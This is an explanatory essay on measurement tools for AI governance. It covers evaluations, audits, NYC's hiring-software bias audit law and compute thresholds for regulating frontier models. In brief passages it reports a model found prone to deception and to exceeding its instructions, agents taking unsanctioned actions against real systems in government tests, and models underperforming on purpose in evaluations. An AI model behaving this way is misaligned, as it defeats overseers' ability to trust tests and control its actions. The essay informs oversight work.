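# Tools for measuring and monitoring AI as inputs to governance, and how to choose which to build

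## What measurement can give a decision about AI

Technical AI governance is the use of technical analysis and tools to support decisions about building, releasing, using and restricting AI. Its tools include tests of whether a model can break into computer networks, counts of the computation used to train it, checks on where AI chips are, and detectors for AI-written text. Companies use these tools when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them when deciding whom to regulate. Outside assessors use them to check companies' claims. This definition follows *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025).

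Demand for such tools has exceeded supply. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China with existing research and found that many of the techniques the texts relied on were immature or did not exist. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At the time, nobody had a method for verifying even that a developer was training a large model.

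Decision-makers also lack basic facts about AI. Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score AI developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 89 per cent on the capabilities of their systems, 47 on risks, 31 on mitigations and 15 on impacts. Bucknall acknowledges that the score for impacts may be so low because developers have no good way to measure impacts and so have little to report. He adds that decision-makers need this information even if they decide to leave AI unregulated.

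### One release decision

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor scores on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Jain said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Dropping the release was a governance decision, meaning a choice by a company, regulator, court or legislature about how to build, release, use or restrict AI.

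The alignment tests were evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, tends to do or causes under stated conditions. OpenAI was measuring tendencies. Testing whether the model could break into a hospital's network would have measured a capability, and counting hospital break-ins after release would have measured an effect. The results can easily differ, since a model may be able to do something that it almost never does.

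Monitoring is repeated or continuous observation of AI systems, their use, their hardware or the field as a whole. OpenAI would have needed it if the release had gone ahead. Developers keep adding tools and products around a model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, warns that an assessment from a single moment can quickly go out of date. Monitoring is also useful before release, because the tests themselves can need watching. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

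Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, finding out what data went into a model is open-ended assessment, while confirming that a developer used a particular dataset is verification. In OpenAI's case, someone might have wanted to verify that the company tested the version it meant to ship.

An audit checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard, and the auditor reports the result to others. It usually includes both evaluations and verifications. An auditor at OpenAI might compare the handling of GPT-6.1 Astra with the company's own written release rules by checking records, talking to staff and testing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits need a meaningful standard and strong incentives for companies to meet it.

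All of this depends on access, meaning what an assessor may see and use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Black-box access lets an assessor send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole system and lets the assessor train it further. Time also varies widely. Two outside assessors, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

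Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update to an existing model. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information, and they suggest it for when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. More access can expose company secrets, because an assessor who sees next-word probabilities can work out parts of a model's design. It also takes up the time of company staff, who have to supervise the visit. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit both problems with methods already common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and a dedicated liaison.

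### What technical work can contribute

Reuel and colleagues name three ways technical work can contribute to governance. It can identify where someone needs to act. For example, researchers who track progress in AI video generation can predict the risk of deepfakes and alert governments early. It can inform a choice between options, such as whether to make developers register their models or only disclose facts about them. It can also improve the options by making rules enforceable. If assessors could test a model robustly with only black-box access, more outsiders could audit it, and a safety requirement would be easier to enforce.

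They then lay out the field as a grid of six capacities, which are things a decision-maker may want to be able to do, and four targets, which are the parts of an AI system to which those capacities apply. The targets are data, compute (the chips and processing time), models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | An example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Telling AI training apart from other heavy computing by its pattern of processor use | Compute |
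| Access | Letting researchers study logs of real conversations without exposing the users | Deployment |
| Verification | Confirming that a developer trained a model on the dataset it names | Data |
| Security | Stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Models and algorithms |
| Operationalisation | Turning "protect consumers" into a requirement that a developer can measure and meet | All four |
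| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how fast the computation behind leading models grows | All four |

The grid lists problems, and many of the tools on it are hypothetical. Its makers do not claim that anyone can build them. Some of the goals conflict. For example, wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. The makers also warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of answering social and moral questions with technical fixes alone, which can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems. In their view, solving everything on the grid would not solve AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary from interface, the European think tank where one of the co-authors works, calls a purely technical approach unlikely to succeed.

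Reuel and colleagues worry most about surveillance. Chip features that let a regulator see large private training runs could also let a government watch individuals who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. They think careful design can limit this, for instance with chips that send out data only when their owner volunteers to prove something. But the tool would then work only on people willing to cooperate, and a regulator may care most about those who refuse.

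### From the worry to the result

A tool affects a decision through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Someone names a property of concern, picks a measure to stand in for it, and runs the measure. The result is compared with a threshold, the value at which a rule or policy prescribes a different action. A person with authority then has to receive the result and act on it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the property was whether the model stays within the limits its users set and reports honestly on its work. The measure was OpenAI's set of alignment tests, on which the model did worse than earlier models. On the threshold, The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had the authority to act and cancelled the release.

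A measure is valid to the degree that it captures what the decision is about. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, is a good stand-in for an abstract quality such as reasoning. Reuel and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions meant to measure a model's understanding, though it is unclear how far correct answers indicate understanding. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that such weak links between benchmarks and the qualities they are meant to measure can lead to policy conclusions without robust evidence.

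Averaging scores from many benchmarks tends to cancel errors that point in different directions, but not an error that all the benchmarks share. AI tests have an obvious candidate for a shared error, because developers train models on text from the web, which often includes test questions. Reuel and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rewrote a popular set of maths problems at matching difficulty and saw steep drops in the scores of some models, whose original scores had overstated their ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses averaging but turns instead to psychology, which has formal models for checking whether noisy questionnaires track traits such as personality.

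A valid measure can still lack reliability, which is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same answer. According to Bucknall, AI tests are often unreliable because developers keep several versions of a model in circulation and because different hardware or software can change the result. Results also vary by chance. If a model oversteps its authority in 2 per cent of tasks, a test of 50 tasks will show no overstep with probability 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With 300 tasks the probability falls to about 0.2 per cent, but the test costs six times as much and may take longer than a week of access allows.

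A model that does nothing dangerous in a test may still be able to, because the testers may have asked badly. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, by trying different wordings, giving it tools, or using a version without trained-in refusals. Reuel and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour can give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence the harder the testers tried, and a reader who does not know how hard they tried cannot conclude much from it. Capable models may also underperform on purpose, which *Frontier AI Auditing* expects to become more likely.

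These failures lead to false negatives, where a tool misses a real problem, and false positives, where it reports a problem that doesn't exist. In a release decision, a false negative puts a dangerous model on the market and a false positive keeps a safe one off it. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving assessors more access and time reduces both errors, because they can probe for hidden abilities and rerun tests that gave odd results. Which error is worse depends on the decision, so judging a tool's error rates requires knowing what the tool is for.

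Error rates also mislead without the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain the thing sought. Suppose a detector scans conversations with a released model for attempts at misuse. It flags 99 per cent of real attempts and 1 per cent of innocent conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt. In a million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 real attempts and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). A company could sensibly use such a detector to select conversations for human review, but if it used the detector to ban customers automatically, almost everyone it banned would be innocent.

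### From the result to the action

Even an accurate result needs a well-chosen threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, defining the chips by technical specifications. Officials measured the chips correctly, but their threshold let Nvidia sell a compliant chip, the A800. According to an analysis that Reuel and colleagues quote, the A800 could still perform complex AI tasks and was a top seller in China until the government tightened the rules a year later.

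Bucknall thinks thresholds go wrong partly because communication between policymakers and engineers goes only one way. Engineers can work out several ways to count the computation in a training run, but they cannot choose among them until policymakers tell them what the threshold is for. If a legislature wants to cover only a handful of models, for example, the threshold has to be high, and the details of counting follow from that.

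A result above the threshold may then reach nobody who can use it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Many of these governments are building the capacity to observe, but it is much less clear what they would do if they observed something alarming.

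OpenAI had the opposite arrangement, with the tests and the authority to act on them inside one company. This let it act quickly on a result, and in this case it acted against its commercial interest. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that the arrangement is fragile because the same firm competes on capability and speed while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. One good decision is therefore weak evidence that the company will decide well next time, when the pressure may be greater.

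Acting on a measurement gets harder with time. Before release, a company can simply wait. After release, Reuel and colleagues report, it can restrict certain users, limit how often they may use the model, remove features, bar particular uses or, at the extreme, shut the model down, which could disrupt every business that relies on it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot shut down the copies other people hold. This is one reason why tests before release can matter more than their accuracy alone would suggest. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before launch.

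### What to ask of a tool

A well-scoped tool gives a named decision-maker the answer to a stated question, with known error and known limits. To judge how close a tool comes to this, one can ask which decision it was meant to serve, whose decision it was, what the tool actually measures, how wrong it can be and in which direction, and whether the result changed anything. A programme that funds tools with no decision in view postpones these questions until someone tries to use the tools.

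OpenAI's tests do well on most of these questions. OpenAI had to decide whether to go ahead with the October release, and the results led it to cancel. The tests measured tendencies to deceive and to overstep, which are close to what a customer would worry about. They do less well on error. "The bar" is a threshold without a number, and an outsider cannot tell how near the model came to it or how often the tests would fail a sound model.

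People most easily skip the question of whether a measurement would change the decision. A valid, reliable and expensive test can still leave a decision unchanged, because the company would have released the model whatever the score, or because the regulator had no power to stop it. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before. The value is zero if every possible result would lead to the same action.

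## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor measure bias in the software they use to screen job applicants, but it does not require them to act on the result. The city council passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers and software vendors have since published more than a hundred of these audits. Researchers have studied the audits and the many employers that published none.

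### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines these as tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Software that ranks job applicants can qualify, but software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite does not, because those people haven't applied yet. The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, remote jobs that belong to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city.

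An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve or license auditors. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. Ten business days before using a tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

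Employers bear these duties even though most rent their tools from vendors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They explain that the city has little power over vendors, most of which are based elsewhere. But vendors often hold the data that auditors need. One auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles to compliance, and two others had run into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients.

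Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law leaves open whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. They put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation every day. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law in response to complaints. According to the paper, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative and applicants no right to sue.

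Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on whether the tool "substantially assists" a hiring decision. The department defined the phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), after proposing two versions of the rule and holding a hearing on each. A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law therefore covers an employer that gives the score the most weight, but not one that rents the same software and weighs its score equally with an interview and a work sample. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

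Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft. Civil society groups asked the department to drop the "substantially assists" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the department did.

### The impact ratio

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one:

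impact ratio = (group's selected ÷ group's applicants) / (highest selection rate of any group)

When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

The ratio comes from US employment law. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can lose a case even if its ratio is above 0.8, and may be able to justify a lower ratio, for instance by showing that the test measures something the job requires. Developers of fairness software have nevertheless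 built the rule into many of their products. Local Law 144 uses the ratio but sets no minimum.

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 250 from group B. The selection rates are 15 per cent and 24 per cent, so group A's impact ratio is 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625, well below four-fifths. Suppose a smaller employer's tool selects 3 of 20 applicants from group A and 6 of 25 from group B. The rates and the ratio are the same, but the evidence is much weaker. If the tool had selected one more person from group A, the ratio would have been 0.83.

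A standard way to check for chance is to divide the gap between the two rates by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants together, which is 20 per cent at both employers. For the larger employer, z is about 2.4. If the tool had no tendency to favour either group, a gap at least that large would occur about 2 per cent of the time. For the smaller employer, z is 0.75, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 45 per cent of the time.

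The ratio can also make a real disparity look acceptable. If a tool selects 42 per cent of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50 per cent of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the difference is about 11 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and 800 more people in the first group would have advanced at the second group's rate. The city requires no test of statistical significance. For small groups, it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a poor fix because it depends on the group's share of the data and not its size. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a reliable estimate.

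Even a precise ratio does not show whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample and would be useless to the employer. A tool that tested for a skill the job needs might have a ratio of 0.6. Under employment law, it matters whether an employer can justify a gap, but the required calculation covers only the gap's size. The calculation also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and it does not compare the tool with how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

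For scoring tools, comparing how often each group scores above the median can also miss disparities among the top applicants. An employer with 1,000 applicants may interview only the top 50. If two groups were equally likely to score above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1 even if nearly everyone in the top 50 came from one group.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

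That sounds worse than the result from Wright and colleagues, who looked at 13 different reports from the law's first months and found only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Much of the difference arises because they counted individual ratios, while the 53 per cent counts audits with at least one low ratio. The 13 reports had about 30 ratios each, so an audit could fall in the 53 per cent even if all but one of its ratios were high. With that many comparisons, some low ratios will also occur by chance when groups are small.

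Missing data is a bigger problem than either figure suggests. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits had missing information for at least some of them. Auditors must report how many such people there were but leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, they assume that all *x* belong to the group in question. The group's true selection rate then lies between two extremes, depending on whether the tool rejected or selected all of them:

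selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

If the larger employer above had another 100 applicants of unknown group, group A's rate could be as low as 30/300 (10 per cent) or as high as 130/300 (43 per cent). With group B's rate held at 24 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.8. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that applicants of unknown group are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28 per cent.

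The rules also give auditors a lot of freedom over data. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains very little of its own hiring data. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Some auditors used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores, from which a reader can learn nothing about the tool. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split, although the city forbids guessed demographic data.

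*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Dividing by the highest group's rate can never give more than 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

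### How many employers published

Wright and colleagues wanted to know what a determined job seeker could find. In October and November 2023 they had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers, along with the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking everything the students found, the researchers emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

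| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers they already knew had posted audits, which if anything makes the count too high. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants.

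The 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not substantially assist its decisions. It may be waiting for an auditor, have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or have decided to keep a bad result private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

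There is some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios in 386. One employer took down its audit before the study began, and an archived copy has ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

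Wright and colleagues attribute this to employers' legal risk. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives the EEOC and private lawyers evidence for a discrimination case, and no federal agency has offered protection to employers that publish. They argue such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. The one settlement they cite is a weak example, since the $365,000 iTutorGroup paid over software that rejected older applicants is less than a year of maximum fines. But employers weigh expected costs, so if the city almost never fines anyone, even a small chance of a lawsuit is a good reason not to publish.

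### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city's department had found one problem in a sample of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to the compliance websites RiskTemplate (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026) and AI Audits USA (*Local Law 144 statistics*).

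Some of the 17 potential violations may not be real, because an employer may have a legitimate reason to consider itself exempt. But if even half were real, the department missed most of them. A system that relies on complaints was likely to miss many violations, since applicants rarely know whether software scored them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published. More power to investigate would not have been enough, since the Comptroller's figures show that the department had looked at these 32 companies and still found almost nothing.

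The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department has promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. In 2026 the city also enacted Local Law 25, which orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). The study may lead to new rules, but it does not itself change what employers have to do. The department's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, shows no amended rule, though it may be out of date, since it still lists the start of enforcement in July 2023 as a future event.

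Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). New York City also prohibits discrimination in hiring, but the Commission on Human Rights enforces that ban under a separate law, so the department that checks whether an audit exists has no duty to act on a low ratio.

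### A public record or a narrow measure

The case for the law is that outsiders now have data on how some commercial hiring tools treat different groups, where before they had almost none. Gerchick and colleagues have put the data in a form that other researchers can use. The law also created demand for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, three of which (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their own auditing company built to automate the required tests. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had pushed clients to document their AI systems and discuss how they used them. Auditors have an interest in reporting such benefits, but the claim is plausible, because a company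 can't commission an audit without finding out which tool it uses and what data it has. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first step.

Critics reply that the law fixed a narrow measure and let employers decide whether it applied to them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of them use applicant tracking software. Not all of that software scores applicants, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between these figures, but it is unlikely to disappear. The audits are also supposed to be annual, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

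The critics have the stronger case on the question the law was meant to address, whether hiring software discriminates less than before. The public record can't be used to tell, because employers choose whether to appear in it. If ten employers publish ratios one year and the three with the lowest ratios publish nothing the next, the average published ratio rises even though no tool has changed. Legislators elsewhere can still use the record for a smaller purpose, to see what happens when they leave decisions about scope, data and publication to the companies they regulate.

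Wright and colleagues propose extending the law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and requiring employers to file their audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. These changes would let outsiders count the employers that failed to publish a required audit. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This would attach a consequence to audit results for the first time, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to choose flattering data, so the city would first need to tighten its rules on which data audits can use.

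### Which decisions changed

The clearest change by an employer appears in the survey by Wright and colleagues. One company told them that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but, because of the law, does not use them for jobs in New York City. The employer that took down its audit may also have abandoned its tool, but it did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked. Other employers decided to keep their audits private, which changes what they disclose but not necessarily how they hire. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues describe an employer that repaired or replaced a tool because of its impact ratio.

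There is no evidence that the audits changed what applicants do. Even after an hour of training, the students often clicked through nearly twenty pages without finding an audit or a notice. None of the reports they found explained the numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood a low ratio would still not know whether a human recruiter would be fairer. The law also gives most applicants no right to ask for a human recruiter, so their only sure way to avoid the software is not to apply.

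Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city under the law when they published in 2025. The department promised to do better after the Comptroller audited it, not in response to anything in the bias audits.

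## Training compute as a test of which models to regulate

New York City let employers decide whether its hiring law covered them. Legislators who wrote rules for frontier models wanted a test that left less room for argument, so they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds a set threshold takes on additional duties.

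### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. People often confuse it with FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, reports that even official documents mix up the two.

A language model is made of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the total is therefore

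C ≈ 6ND

Meta's Llama 3 family includes models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training the smaller one on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the larger one on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those *N* should be the number used per token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct result is 3.6 × 10^24, but using the full parameter count would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

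Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

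Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 pieces of artificial training data and keeps the best ten has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments, because these do not directly make the model more capable.

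Companies count their own training compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators still have no independent technical way to check the results. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, the research organisation Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly concluded that Meta should have reported the model.

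### What crossing a line triggers

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. Its developer then has the heavier duties listed in the table.

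| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Since January 2026 |
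| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so it excludes some companies that the EU covers. Schwab and colleagues place the French developer Mistral below California's threshold, and Epoch estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold.

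The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the two state laws passed.

### Why legislators chose compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make the main case for using training compute. They argue that it tracks what a model can do, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders could in principle verify it. They consider it the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

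The clearest advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before a model exists, whereas they can test capabilities only afterward. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

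Compute also leaves little to interpretation. Two engineers with the same training records should get similar totals, even when experts disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The Commission considered defining general-purpose models by a precise list of capabilities but concluded that this was not feasible because such models can do so many things. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that most developers can calculate without help.

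The measure also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At half the peak speed of an H100, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that run costs about $11 million, and a run that reaches California's threshold costs about $110 million. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. Those that do can probably afford to submit a notification, though testing a model for systemic risks costs considerably more.

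### Where compute and capability come apart

The most common objection is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If each year they need only a third as much as the year before, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, and a model with that capability would fall below the EU's threshold. The largest training runs are also growing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is a sixteenfold increase in two years. At that rate, a model just over the threshold would soon be far from the frontier.

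A threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to catch the most advanced models of the day should rise as those models use more compute. The EU has chosen the second purpose, at least in the text of the Act, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid does not become less dangerous when a rival trains a better one. Defences may improve in the meantime, but that depends little on how much compute the most advanced models use.

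Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can train a large model and then use its outputs to train a smaller one that gains much of the larger model's ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the computation used to generate private training data but not the computation used to train the large model. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens of training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a 70-billion-parameter model then trains on 15 trillion tokens that include this data, the total is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If the developer also had to count the large model's training, the total would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

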